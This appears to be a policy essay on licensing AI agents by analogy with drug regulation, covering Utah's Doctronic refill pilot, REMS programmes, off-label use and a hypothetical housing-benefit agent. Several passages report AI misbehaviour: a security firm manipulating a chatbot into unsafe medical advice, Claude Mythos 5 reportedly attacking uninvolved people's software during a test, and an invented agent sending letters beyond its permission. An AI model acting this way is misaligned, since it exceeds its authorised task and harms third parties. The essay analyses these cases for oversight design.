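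It defended this compromise partly by pointing out that Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. The comparison only partly supports the compromise, as the memorandum concedes, because pharmacists talk to customers face to face and may already know their prescription history. The office also argued that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with its requirement that patients have laboratory tests before renewing the blood thinners or chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug.

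BriefGlance's *AI Doctor's $40M Boost Fuels Prescription Revolution Amid Safety Fears* reports that in March a security firm manipulated a Doctronic chatbot into giving unsafe medical advice. Doctronic and the state replied that the firm had tested the general chatbot, not the more restricted system in the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, acknowledges that an outside test found potential vulnerabilities to hostile users, but considers harm to typical users unlikely and notes that hard stops block controlled substances.

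The reply is partly fair, since an agent's safety depends on its configuration. But two products from one company may share a model and its weaknesses, and outsiders cannot check whether they do if the contract does not name the model.

### The early results

In May, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. The same figures were still circulating in October, when *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) repeated them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the details and cautions that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

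Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72 and passed the other 28 to a doctor. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other six or seven. A second doctor reviewed those and accepted all but about two. The second published figure, 97%, is the share of recommendations that at least one of the two doctors accepted. The doctors considered about nine of the 28 referrals overcautious.

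The 97% agreement rate is biased upward. Cases got a second opinion only when the first doctor objected, so the second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also send a sample of the accepted renewals to a second doctor, who might object to a few. Both doctors also judged the renewal on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, they may well have agreed with it because they didn't know about the fall.

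Neither figure would meet Legion's standard of 98%. Doctronic's AI isn't necessarily worse than Legion's, because Doctronic's list of drugs is far broader. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another. If so, Doctronic's score may be close to the highest that honest reviewers would give any system or colleague. A company that reports 99% agreement may have easy cases, or doctors who approve whatever they see. The state could tell which by slipping in a few clearly wrong renewals and counting how many the doctors catch.

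Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) called the results "very reasonable" and rightly welcomed the excess caution in a new system. By its spring status report, the state had received no reports of serious harm and had seen no disagreement rated above "minor-to-moderate" risk. More worryingly, Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Tuning might reduce the nine needless referrals but increase the two doubtful renewals, and nobody could tell from the first five months' results whether it had.

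Doctronic's pilot has moved more slowly than the company's founders hoped. In January they told Fortune that tens of thousands of Utahns could use the system in its first year, but about seven months in, the pilot was still in phase one. In July the company expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon. The pilot's original term ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the office has extended it or moved any group of drugs into phase two. There may be no results yet from an AI that renews prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval, which the pilot was meant to study.

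### What other fields can learn

Other regulators could copy the form of these contracts fairly directly. The housing-benefit office could begin with caseworkers approving every AI draft, then loosen supervision for one type of application at a time, once the AI had handled enough of that type well. It could also borrow the rule from Nolla's pilot that a severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours and immediately returns the AI to full human review. The pass mark should count wrongful refusals separately from needless referrals, because a single agreement rate can hide a rise in wrongful refusals, which are more dangerous.

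The results transfer less well. A renewal is an unusually easy decision to hand over, because a doctor has already chosen the drug, the patient has already taken it and a pharmacist will check the order. The nearest equivalent in the housing office would be extending an existing award when nothing has changed. A new application has no earlier decision behind it, so it is more like Nolla's task. Utah approved Nolla's pilot only in October 2026.

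We also know little from the pilots about whether patients are better off. In January, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* said the program could improve adherence, reduce hospital visits and lower spending. As of its spring update, the state had no robust evidence of any benefit and had left most measures of benefit for later phases. Even then, the results may be hard to interpret. Someone who renews a blood-pressure drug through the service might otherwise have run out of pills, or might have seen a doctor who noticed the dose was wrong. The office admits it does not know how the people who choose the service differ from those who don't. A comparison group would help, but the Doctronic contract does not require one.

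Utah's bargaining power may be the hardest part of its method for other governments to reproduce. Companies accept monthly reports and staged limits because, without a waiver, prescribing without a licence is illegal. State officials had about 40 more proposals to evaluate when they met the medical board, and they are considering licensing AI somewhat as they license doctors. But an agent that answers customers' complaints or screens job applicants may need no waiver, because the law doesn't reserve those jobs for licensed people. To use Utah's method for such jobs, a government would first have to ban unlicensed agents from doing them.

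## Who would hold the licence, and in which institutions the agent could run

Utah could deal with one company at a time because a company such as Doctronic both builds its software and runs the service. Most agents involve more organisations. The housing-benefit agent, for example, might use one firm's language model inside another firm's product, in a city office. If the agent wrongly refuses a family's application, the regulator has to decide which of the three to hold responsible. Governments avoid this choice with medicines by licensing several parties, each for a different part of the job.

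### Several licences for one prescription

Before a patient in the United States can collect pimavanserin, FDA must approve the drug, a state medical board must license the doctor, and a state pharmacy board must license the pharmacy. For opioids and other controlled drugs, the doctor also needs a federal registration. Each authority can act without the others, so a medical board can suspend a doctor who prescribes recklessly while other doctors' patients still get their medicine.

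These licences don't usually tie a drug to a place. Patients take pimavanserin at home, unsupervised. For drugs with especially serious risks, FDA can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS. Congress created this power in 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx was linked to many deaths from heart attack and stroke. FDA specifies what the programme must contain, but the manufacturer designs it, runs it and reports on how well it is working, according to HHS OIG's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020). The strictest programmes restrict distribution so that only certified prescribers, pharmacies or care settings may supply the drug. This is the closest parallel in drug regulation to licensing an agent for particular institutions.

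### A drug that never leaves the clinic

Esketamine, which Johnson & Johnson sells as Spravato, is a nasal spray for depression that other drugs have failed to relieve. It can heavily sedate patients, make them feel detached from themselves and slow their breathing, and some people may abuse it. J&J Medical Connect's *SPRAVATO® REMS Patient Monitoring Form Overview* explains that clinics must therefore never give patients the spray to take home. Patients use it in a certified healthcare setting while a health worker watches, then stay for at least two hours. According to J&J Medical Connect, staff measure the patient's blood oxygen during that time, then decide whether the patient is well enough to leave.

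The clinic has to enrol as an institution. UCR Health (2019) requires staff at one Californian university's clinics to name an authorised representative, who enrols the clinic. Pharmacies that handle the drug also need certification. Outpatients join a registry, which researchers use to study side effects in ordinary practice.

Most of these rules are easy to enforce because they control who has the drug. A clinic without certification can't get it, and patients can't take too much at home because they don't have any there. A busy clinic could still send a patient away after an hour, but its staff would have to break the rule knowingly.

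### The fentanyl programme

Fentanyl is 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine. Some fast-acting versions, absorbed through the lining of the mouth or nose, treat sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock and have become tolerant to them. The same dose can stop the breathing of someone who is not tolerant. The FDA counts patients as tolerant if they have taken at least 60 mg of oral morphine a day, or the equivalent, for a week or longer.

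In December 2011 FDA approved a single programme for all these products, the TIRF REMS (TIRF stands for "transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl"), which started in March 2012. Prescribers and pharmacists had to complete training and enrol, distributors could supply only certified pharmacies, and patients had to sign an agreement with their doctor. By the five-year report, the programme had enrolled 8,151 prescribers, 42,665 pharmacies and 42,164 patients.

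Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, examined how well this worked, using 4,877 pages of documents they obtained from FDA under freedom-of-information law. The documents included surveys in which, after a year, 87% of prescribers knew that the drugs could fatally slow the breathing of patients without tolerance. But the manufacturers ran the surveys and paid each prescriber $125 to take part, and over five years only about 6% of the prescribers they contacted replied before the surveys closed.

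FDA learned much more from insurance claims. It asked for an analysis of them in 2015, and the manufacturers reported that 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) had not been taking enough opioids in the week before their prescription to count as tolerant. A year later, the manufacturers gave separate figures for each product, ranging from 34.6% to 55.4%.

The true share is uncertain. HHS OIG gives 42% for the same 2015 report, counting patients when they first received one of these drugs. Claims can also miss opioids received in hospital or paid for in cash, so some of these patients may have been tolerant. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) used a more lenient test on Medicare claims from 2010 to 2014. It counted a patient as lacking tolerance only if the average dose was too low in every period checked, from the previous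 week to the previous 90 days. Before the programme began, an average of 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance by that test. The share fell by more than a fifth at the launch and kept falling.

So the programme probably did some good, but the other effects that Fleischman and colleagues measured were weaker. Total prescribing dropped by 27% at the launch and began rising again about a year later. Over the five years, 72% of prescriptions went to people with no cancer diagnosis in the year they filled them, and the launch made no clear difference to that share.

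Under the programme, manufacturers could warn, suspend or remove a doctor who prescribed to a patient without tolerance, but Rollman and colleagues found no report that a manufacturer had removed anyone for this. The manufacturers looked for violations in call-centre reports, the programme's own database and similar sources. From the second year onwards they found no cases there, although the claims suggested there were thousands.

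FDA mostly responded by asking for more data. In 2014 it told the manufacturers to track prescriptions to patients without tolerance, in 2015 it requested the claims analysis, and in 2016 it asked for more detail in that analysis. It did not conclude until December 2017 that the programme was not meeting its overall goal. Earlier, it had loosened a safeguard that required doctors to sign the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". After manufacturers and some doctors complained that the requirements restricted clinical judgement, FDA changed the wording so that doctors confirmed only that they understood what tolerance meant.

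FDA also had limited power to make the manufacturers comply. HHS OIG recommended that FDA seek more and lists that recommendation as still open.

The rules eventually became much stricter. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers*, doctors must now document a patient's opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and the pharmacy must verify it before the programme authorises the pharmacist to dispense the drug. These changes took full effect on 29 March 2021, nine years after the programme began. In September 2024 the manufacturers stopped making the drugs for their own reasons, when fewer than 150 patients were still taking them. The effect of the stricter checks is hard to isolate, because doctors had been prescribing fewer opioids of all kinds since 2012.

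For most of its history, the fentanyl programme certified people and relied on them to follow their training, whereas Spravato's rules control the drug's physical location. An agent's licence could work either way. A city could promise that only trained caseworkers will use the agent, or the agent could be built to start only for them.

### Licensing the model developer

The developer of the underlying model knows the most about how it was trained and where it fails. In its discussion paper on generative AI, FDA suggests that developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other firms build products, could voluntarily send it a confidential "master file". This would give FDA some of that knowledge without licensing the model.

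FDA already uses such files for drugs. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) gives the example of a firm that makes gel capsules. It may not want to tell the drug companies that buy its capsules exactly what is in them, but FDA needs to know when it assesses a drug that comes in one. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the file for a model could cover:

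- the model's architecture and the sources of its training data;
- supported uses, known limitations and the ways it fails;
- results on health-related tests, including results for different groups of patients;
- safety guardrails, commitments about updates, and whether the model keeps logs that an auditor could use.

A company seeking approval for a medical device could, with the developer's permission, refer FDA's reviewers to the developer's file on the model. Submitting that file would not clear the model for any medical use. The device company would still have to show that its finished product was safe and effective for the intended users and setting.

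FDA is right to judge the finished product, but the device company would be responsible for a component whose known failures might be described in a file the company could not read. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in the EU, where the AI Act divides duties among the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer, and agents widen the gaps in what each of them knows. A regulator could make the file compulsory and let licence applicants read the part about known failures. FDA has also asked how device companies could detect and respond to changes in somebody else's model. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers.

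A developer can also decide who gets its model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software under Project Glasswing. This closely resembles restricted distribution, with chosen recipients and a stated purpose, but Anthropic set the terms itself, and no regulator had to approve them or any later change. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

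Both decisions may have been sensible. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. But a private restriction binds only the company that adopts it, so a competitor with an equally capable model could have sold it to anyone.

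A licence held only by the developer would be a poor way to control how a housing office uses an agent. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off a customer within minutes. It may see the text that passes through the model, but not whether a caseworker reads the result. If customers can download the model and run it themselves, the developer may see nothing and have no way to stop them.

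### Licensing the firm that builds the agent

The firm that turns a model into a working agent is the closest counterpart to a drug manufacturer. It chooses the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, so it is best placed to write most of the safety case. It can also build some licence terms into the software, such as the limit of 40 applications a day.

Relying on the builder to police its customers would be a mistake, though. The fentanyl manufacturers could suspend doctors, but each suspension might have cost them sales. HHS OIG adds that some opioid manufacturers marketed their drugs deceptively, which undermined the training they were supposed to provide. An agent builder that charges the city for each application would have a similar reason not to check closely how the city uses the agent. In the fentanyl case, the useful evidence came from insurance claims, which insurers kept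 for other purposes.

### Licensing the institution

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a law firm built around AI. The firm's AI assistant helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, up to £10,000 according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Approval took eight months, and co-founder Philip Young told the Law Gazette that the regulator had put him "through a grilling".

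The SRA bars the assistant from proposing case law, because language models are prone to inventing cases, and from taking any step the client has not approved. The firm supervises claims more closely during the launch phase. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the assistant produces, and the firm must carry insurance. If a letter to a debtor is wrong, the client knows whom to complain to, and the regulator can discipline a solicitor as well as the firm.

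Garfield.Law's licence is much broader than its product. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists the firm as authorised for five kinds of reserved legal work, including conducting litigation, appearing in court and probate. The firm has considered moving into small claims over housing disrepair. These disputes are often messier than a company's claim for an unpaid invoice, but the firm's current authorisation to conduct litigation may already cover both. The SRA has said it will monitor the firm closely.

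An institution can usually see misuse before outsiders do, but it may not want to report it. At Garfield, Young is both head of legal practice and head of finance and administration, the two posts with special responsibility for keeping a licensed firm within the rules. This is understandable in a small firm, but it leaves nobody independent in either post. Other law firms can also offer the assistant under their own names, but their solicitors, who did not build it, must then supervise it.

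### Licensing the agent like a doctor

In November 2025, Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that governments license medical AI much as they license clinicians. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* summarises the plan. The AI would first pass a version of the national board examinations, then work under supervision in accredited centres, as a newly qualified doctor does in a residency. Its licence would define what it may do, for which patients and with how much independence.

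Each hospital would then decide which of the licensed functions to allow. Hospitals already do this with doctors. A surgeon's licence, for example, does not entitle her to perform every operation in every hospital. A hospital committee would monitor the results and could withdraw a function or switch the AI off. Every year the AI would take updated tests, and a licensing board would review its clinical record. The board could put the AI on probation, require changes, or suspend or revoke the licence, and would publish these actions in a database.

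The comparison with doctors is weakest on discipline. A doctor has a reason to be careful because she could lose her career, but putting an AI on probation matters only to the company that sells it. Suspending an AI nationally could also remove it from hundreds of hospitals at once, including those that supervise it well, whereas suspending a doctor removes one person. An annual test may be too infrequent if the developer replaces the model every few months.

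Local permission partly solves the problem of scale, because one hospital can stop the AI without affecting the others. I think this is the most useful part of the proposal, and it would work just as well if the builder held the main licence.

Bressman and colleagues would also make liability depend on how independently the AI works. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable under a restricted licence or for a riskier task, and liability would move to the developer where the AI works more independently on less risky tasks. Holding the clinician liable is fair only if the hospital, which sets the workload, leaves enough time to catch mistakes.

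### Three breaches in the housing office

Suppose each of three things goes wrong with the invented housing-benefit licence. The table shows who could notice and who could stop it.

| Breach | Model developer | Agent builder | Housing office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers approve drafts without reading them | Cannot see it | May see approvals arriving within seconds, if it keeps the logs; can suspend the office's access | The team leader can see it and stop it, but has a backlog to clear |
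| The model behind release 3.1 changes | Knows, and can restore the old model | Learns of it if the developer gives notice or its own tests catch the change; can stop supplying the agent | May notice odd drafts; can switch the agent off |
| The office sends it self-employed applicants | May see the text, but probably doesn't know the licence terms | Can see it in the logs and block such cases | Knows, or ought to know, and can stop it |

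The office is best placed to deal with unread drafts, and the developer is best placed to deal with a changed model. If either held the only licence, the regulator would have little power over the other. The regulator should probably split the duties, as it does for drugs. The builder would hold the main licence for the agent and its use. Each office would need a certificate, which it could lose without affecting offices in other cities. The developer would not need a licence for this use, but the builder could get one only if the developer had promised to keep the approved model available and announce any change.

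The builder could then enforce the certificate with something like the authorisation that pharmacists now need to dispense fentanyl. Each morning, its server would start the agent only if the office held a valid certificate, the approved release was installed and at least four trained caseworkers had logged in. This would stop an office from breaking the staffing rule through forgetfulness, though it could still cheat by sharing passwords. The regulator would need the power to order a shutdown itself, since the builder may be reluctant to cut off a paying customer.

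Issuing certificates to 300 cities should be manageable, given that the fentanyl programme enrolled more than 42,000 pharmacies. Finding out what happens in each office is harder. The minimum of four caseworkers would also exclude small institutions, such as a town with only three, however careful their staff were. The regulator could let neighbouring towns share a reviewing team, or approve a smaller version of the use with a lower daily limit, which would be 30 applications for three caseworkers. The smaller version would need its own safety case, including who checks the refusals when one of the three is ill.

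## What off-label use means and whether to allow it for agents

A town with only three caseworkers might use the agent without waiting for its builder to write a safety case for small offices. The agent would still run on the town's computers, and the manager might decide that three careful people are enough. Doctors make similar decisions about medicines every day, and U.S. law usually allows them to.

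### What doctors may do and companies may not

Once FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors may generally prescribe it for any other use they judge medically appropriate for the patient. FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* lists the main kinds of off-label use: a different disease, a different dose, or a different way of giving the drug, such as a liquid instead of a capsule. Prescribing to an age group the label doesn't cover also counts. FDA regulates the drug and its label but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (2019), has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine. Doctors must still obey the laws on controlled drugs and the rules of their state medical boards.

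The manufacturer has much less freedom, although no American statute expressly bans off-label promotion. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, described the government's reasoning in *United States v. Caronia*. Selling a "misbranded" drug is a crime, and a drug is misbranded if its labelling lacks adequate directions for its intended use. A company that advertises an epilepsy drug for migraine shows that it intends the drug for migraine, but the label has no directions for that use. The FDA also argues that if companies could promote any use they liked, they could get approval for one and never run proper trials for the others.

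Doctors have good reasons to prescribe off-label. The patient may have a rare disease that no approved drug treats, or may have tried all the approved drugs without success. If a drug's patent has expired, there may be nobody willing to pay for a trial of a new use. In cancer, more than half of drug use is off-label, according to the Congressional Research Service. Companies have also tested many drugs only in adults. *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population*, a review of studies from 2012 to 2022, found that the off-label share of children's prescriptions ranged from 3.3% in one Italian study to 94% among newborns in intensive care in Ireland. A rule that confined doctors to the label would leave those newborns with very few medicines.

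### How common off-label prescribing is

*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) gives the best-known count of off-label prescribing. It covers 160 common drugs, using a national survey of doctors' prescribing in 2001. About 21% of use was off-label, or some 150 million instances, and 73% of that off-label use had little or no scientific support.

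Newer estimates depend heavily on the definition of off-label use. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, analysed 1.6 million American prescriptions from 2016 to 2021. They counted 25% as off-label if a drug only had to be approved for some condition the patient had, and 44% if it had to be approved for the condition linked to that prescription. Trazodone, for example, is approved only for depression, but doctors often prescribe it for insomnia. If a patient has both conditions and takes it to sleep, the prescription is off-label only under the second definition. Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe (2025), in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, estimated that at least 85% of the 24 million trazodone prescriptions filled in 2019 were off-label.

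Doctors often don't know that they are prescribing off-label. In a survey reported by American Medical News (2009), they correctly identified whether the FDA had approved a drug for a given use only about half the time.

Widespread acceptance among doctors is also weak evidence that a use is safe. The Quebec study found that off-label harm was concentrated in uses without strong evidence. FDA's own examples include encainide and flecainide, the heart drugs that increased deaths in the CAST trial. The agency had approved them only for life-threatening rhythm disturbances, and their labels noted the lack of information about patients with a recent heart attack. Doctors still prescribed them to such patients for minor disturbances. Pimavanserin's label has a boxed warning because doctors commonly gave related drugs to elderly people with dementia, and later trials linked that use to more deaths.

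### Neurontin

The case for letting doctors prescribe off-label depends on them exercising independent judgement. Warner-Lambert, which sold the epilepsy drug Neurontin, spent years undermining that judgement. FDA had approved the drug in December 1993 only as an addition to other epilepsy medicines. According to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004), the company promoted it for bipolar disorder, pain, migraine, attention deficit disorder and several other conditions. It promoted Neurontin as a sole treatment for epilepsy after FDA had specifically rejected that use, and for bipolar disorder even though a study had found that a placebo worked as well or better.

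The company paid doctors to attend "consultants meetings" that involved little consulting, some of them in Hawaii or at the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta. It paid other doctors to let a sales representative sit in on appointments with patients and suggest treatments. When a speaker planned to criticise the drug at a supposedly independent medical event, the company planted people in the audience to ask questions that would make it look good.

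Warner-Lambert also decided not to seek approval for the new uses. Neurontin's patent was about to expire, and the company was developing a successor drug that would have had to compete with cheap copies of Neurontin for those patients if the new uses were approved. So the company sold Neurontin for those uses without first showing FDA that it worked.

Sales of Neurontin to the Department of Veterans Affairs rose from $287,000 in 1994 to $43.2 million in 2002. Radley and colleagues found that 83% of gabapentin use, the drug's active ingredient, was off-label in 2001, although the Department of Justice acknowledges that illegal marketing did not cause all the off-label sales. The case began when David Franklin, a former employee, sued on the government's behalf. The company pleaded guilty and paid more than $430 million, including a $240 million criminal fine.

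An agent builder could promote an unlicensed use much more cheaply, for example by adding a "school meals" template to the housing-benefit agent's menu. An office might reasonably assume that everything on the menu is licensed.

### Caronia and the 2025 guidance

American courts have since made it harder to stop companies from promoting off-label uses. Alfred Caronia was a sales representative for Xyrem, a powerful sedative for narcolepsy. Its active ingredient, GHB, is notorious as a date-rape drug. In October 2005 a doctor working with investigators posed as a customer and recorded Caronia agreeing that doctors could use Xyrem for muscle disorders and chronic pain. Caronia called it "a very safe drug", although its label carried a boxed warning. A jury convicted him of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug.

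The appeals court threw out the conviction in December 2012, by two votes to one. The majority held that the constitutional right to free speech protects companies and their staff from prosecution for truthful, non-misleading promotion of a lawful off-label use of an approved drug, as Gerson, Goldstein and colleagues (2012) summarise in *Second Circuit Rules That Certain Off-Label Use Speech Is Protected Under Constitution*. The dissenting judge thought Caronia's words had served only as evidence of what the drug was for, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Court Vacates Conviction for Truthful Off-Label Promotion of FDA-Approved Drug*. The majority left open whether prosecutors could still use promotion as such evidence.

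Justia's *United States v. Caronia* (2012) notes that the court limited its ruling to drugs whose off-label use is not prohibited. If a government lets offices use an agent outside its licence, American courts might also protect the builder's right to advertise those uses truthfully, but the builder has a much weaker claim if the use itself is illegal. A regulator in the United States may therefore be unable to allow off-licence use while stopping builders from promoting it, as drug law was meant to do.

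FDA has tried to find a middle way. Its guidance *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) describes what companies can send doctors about unapproved uses without FDA treating it, on its own, as evidence of a new intended use. They can share sound journal articles, clinical guidelines and textbooks, and add their own presentations of them. They should state that FDA has not approved the use, disclose the drug's serious risks and the authors' financial ties to the company, and describe any sound studies with the opposite conclusion. They should also keep this material separate from advertising, on web pages that don't link directly to each other. The guidance is not binding, and in March 2026 FDA still listed it as "not for current implementation" while the White House budget office reviewed its information requirements.

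A builder could follow similar rules. For example, it could send cities an independent evaluation of the agent on school-meal applications, along with a clear statement that this use is unlicensed. But agent licensing should not copy a rule FDA finalised in 2021, under which a company does not "intend" an unapproved use merely because it knows doctors prescribe the drug that way. The rule is fair to drug companies because they can't intercept prescriptions. An agent builder with access to the logs, however, may see unlicensed use as it happens and be able to block it. A builder that knows of unlicensed use should therefore have to block it or tell the regulator.

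### What counts as off-label use of an agent

Somebody uses an agent off-label when they choose, for an honest purpose, to use it for a task, group of people or setting outside its licence. Several other problems look similar but need different treatment.

Misuse is use for a wrongful purpose. A caseworker who has the agent look up her ex-husband's income, for example, is misusing it, and the remedy is to discipline her under privacy law.

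The EU's AI Act has a broader category, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Misuse in this sense doesn't require bad intent, so it includes much honest off-label use. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of such use and warn about them in the instructions, and the deployer must take measures to follow those instructions. The Act therefore gives a housing office nothing like a doctor's general freedom to depart from the label, though these duties are not yet in force.

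The setting can also change without anyone choosing to use the agent differently. If a warehouse opens nearby, the share of applicants with irregular working hours might rise from 1% to 20%. Every application would still be within the licence, but the original tests would be much less informative.

An agent can also exceed its task on its own initiative, which no drug can do. During a security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of uninvolved people, although nobody had chosen that use.

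### Four cases in the housing office

Suppose the city's school-meals team borrows the housing-benefit agent. The idea is sensible because both jobs involve comparing a family's income with official records. But the school-meals rules may count income differently, and the team hasn't been trained to use the agent. This is a simple case of off-label use, since a responsible person has a good reason for giving the agent a new task.

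In the second case, a woman at the counter asks whether her landlord can evict her while her application is pending. The clerk types the question into the agent and reads out the answer. This is also off-label use, though on a tiny scale, and any builder that provides a text box should foresee it. The woman could still lose her home if the answer is wrong. If a city lawyer had asked the same question and checked the answer, the use would have been much closer to a doctor's off-label use of a drug.

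The office then develops a backlog, and the manager installs a script that approves every draft automatically. A licence that described only the task and the applicants would still cover the agent, because neither has changed. But the office has removed the main reason for thinking the agent was safe, which was that caseworkers read its drafts. If the caseworkers had instead slowly stopped reading them, the danger would be much the same, but a rule on off-label use would have no decision to forbid.

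Finally, the agent starts sending its standard letter to people whose applications are already complete, to get newer payslips that would make its calculations more accurate. It has permission to send the letter only when a document is missing. Some applicants assume they have been refused and give up. Nobody in the office chose this, so it makes little sense to ask whether the office should have been allowed to do it. The office should stop the agent and report a fault to the builder. The case would be less clear if a caseworker had told the agent to do whatever it took to get the figures right.

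### Who stands where the doctor stands

Off-label prescribing is tolerable largely because a doctor with years of training supervises it and is accountable for it. She can examine the patient, change the dose or stop the drug. A medical board can take away her licence, and the patient can sue her. The patient can also usually refuse the drug. FDA suggests that patients ask what studies support the unapproved use and whether an approved treatment might work better.

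Nobody in the housing office combines all of this. The caseworker knows the benefit rules and reads the file, but she has no professional licence to lose and doesn't decide how many files she must read. The manager can decide how to use the agent, but sees few of the files and saves money if the agent does more. The builder understands the agent best but profits from extra use. The family can't take its application to another office and may not know an agent was involved.

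The manager's decision also affects many more people at once. A doctor usually tries a drug off-label on one patient and sees what happens before trying it on another. Changing a setting in the agent affects all 600 applications that month.

Some workplaces have a counterpart to the doctor, such as the solicitors who are accountable for Garfield.Law's assistant. If such a person could do the task herself and checks the result, there is a fairly strong case for allowing her some off-label use. Her job title alone is not enough, because a solicitor who uses the agent to assess a tenant's medical condition has no more relevant training than a clerk.

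### Off-label AI in medicine

Even doctors may be poorly placed to judge an AI system outside its approved use. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that off-label use of such systems is especially risky because a trained model can often do more than its approved purpose. His example is Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which examines brain scans and alerts a doctor to suspected strokes so that urgent cases are seen first. It isn't approved for diagnosis. But if doctors find that its alerts are usually right, they may come to treat an alert as a diagnosis, and eventually a missing alert as reassurance. This could become standard practice without ever being tested. Kim presents this as a possibility and reports no cases of it.

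Kim uses a distinction from Krishnamoorthy, Sjoding and Wiens between two ways to judge a new use: reasoning from how the product works and testing the new use directly. Doctors can use the first for one kind of catheter, which they put into many veins it isn't approved for, because they can check in advance whether its width and flow rate suit the vein. Using Adderall for weight loss requires the second. Nobody could have predicted from the drug's purpose, treating attention deficit disorder, that it would suppress appetite, or worked out a safe dose for weight loss without trials. One doctor nevertheless prescribed it to about 800 children for weight loss.

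Kim puts AI in the second group, with the drugs, which seems right for the quality of an agent's answers. He cites a review in which 70 of 86 AI systems for reading medical images did worse on data from outside their training and validation sets, a few by more than 20%. But an agent's permissions are more like the width of the tube. The school-meals team can establish without a trial that the agent has no access to the payment system, but it would need a trial to establish that the agent calculates entitlement to meals correctly.

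He also writes that off-label use of medical products causes fewer bad outcomes than one might expect, which he attributes to doctors choosing the right kind of safety analysis. This claim is hard to reconcile with the Quebec study, or with the finding that 73% of off-label use had little or no scientific support.

### The case for some latitude

The best argument for allowing off-label use is that some groups are too small for anyone to test. The invented licence lets the agent list foreign-language documents but not rely on them. Suppose the office receives 12 applications a year with documents in Tigrinya. No builder will pay for a trial, and a caseworker who can't read the documents might do better with the agent's translation than with a guess. But even if the agent made no mistakes in a year, its true error rate could still be as high as 22%, since an agent with that rate would have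 about a 5% chance of getting all 12 right ((1 − 0.22)¹² ≈ 0.05).

But if all 300 cities received as many such applications and reported the results, they would have 3,600 cases in a year. If none went wrong, the bound would fall to about one error in 1,200. This is an argument for allowing the use and for requiring reports, because each city alone has too few cases to learn much from.

Off-label use can also lead to discoveries. Some unapproved uses of medicines have become standard care, and a caseworker may similarly notice that the agent is good at spotting families who qualify for help they haven't claimed. But doctors also thought encainide and flecainide helped heart attack survivors, until a trial found that the drugs increased deaths. A regulator can reasonably let an office try a new use on a small scale, but should insist on better evidence before the use spreads.

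A strict ban might also push people toward tools that no one monitors. If the licensed agent refuses to translate a document, the caseworker can paste it into a general chatbot on her phone, where the city has no log and no control over the data. I find this argument persuasive for small, low-risk requests, but less so for the manager's script, which needs access to the office's own systems.

The opposite worry is that allowing off-label use would remove the builder's reason to test anything. Warner-Lambert promoted Neurontin for many uses without seeking approval for them. A builder could likewise get a licence for one easy task and let customers find other uses. A limit on the number of off-label cases would reduce the incentive to do this, since the builder would have to apply for a licence before an off-label use could grow past the limit.

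### Three possible rules

The first rule would copy medicine and allow off-label use when a professional takes responsibility for it. This rule requires little paperwork and suits unusual individual cases, but it depends on the professional being competent in the task and having time to check the work.

Under the second rule, an office could use the agent off-label if it registered the use and reported the results. It would file a short notice giving the task, the reason and the person responsible, and the regulator could object. The permission might end after 100 cases or six months, whichever came first. A hundred cases without an error can't rule out rare errors, but they are enough to decide whether a proper test is worth paying for. Small offices may need help with the cost. Kim mentions a proposal by the law professor David Simon to subsidise health care providers who collect data on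 off-label use in a standard form.

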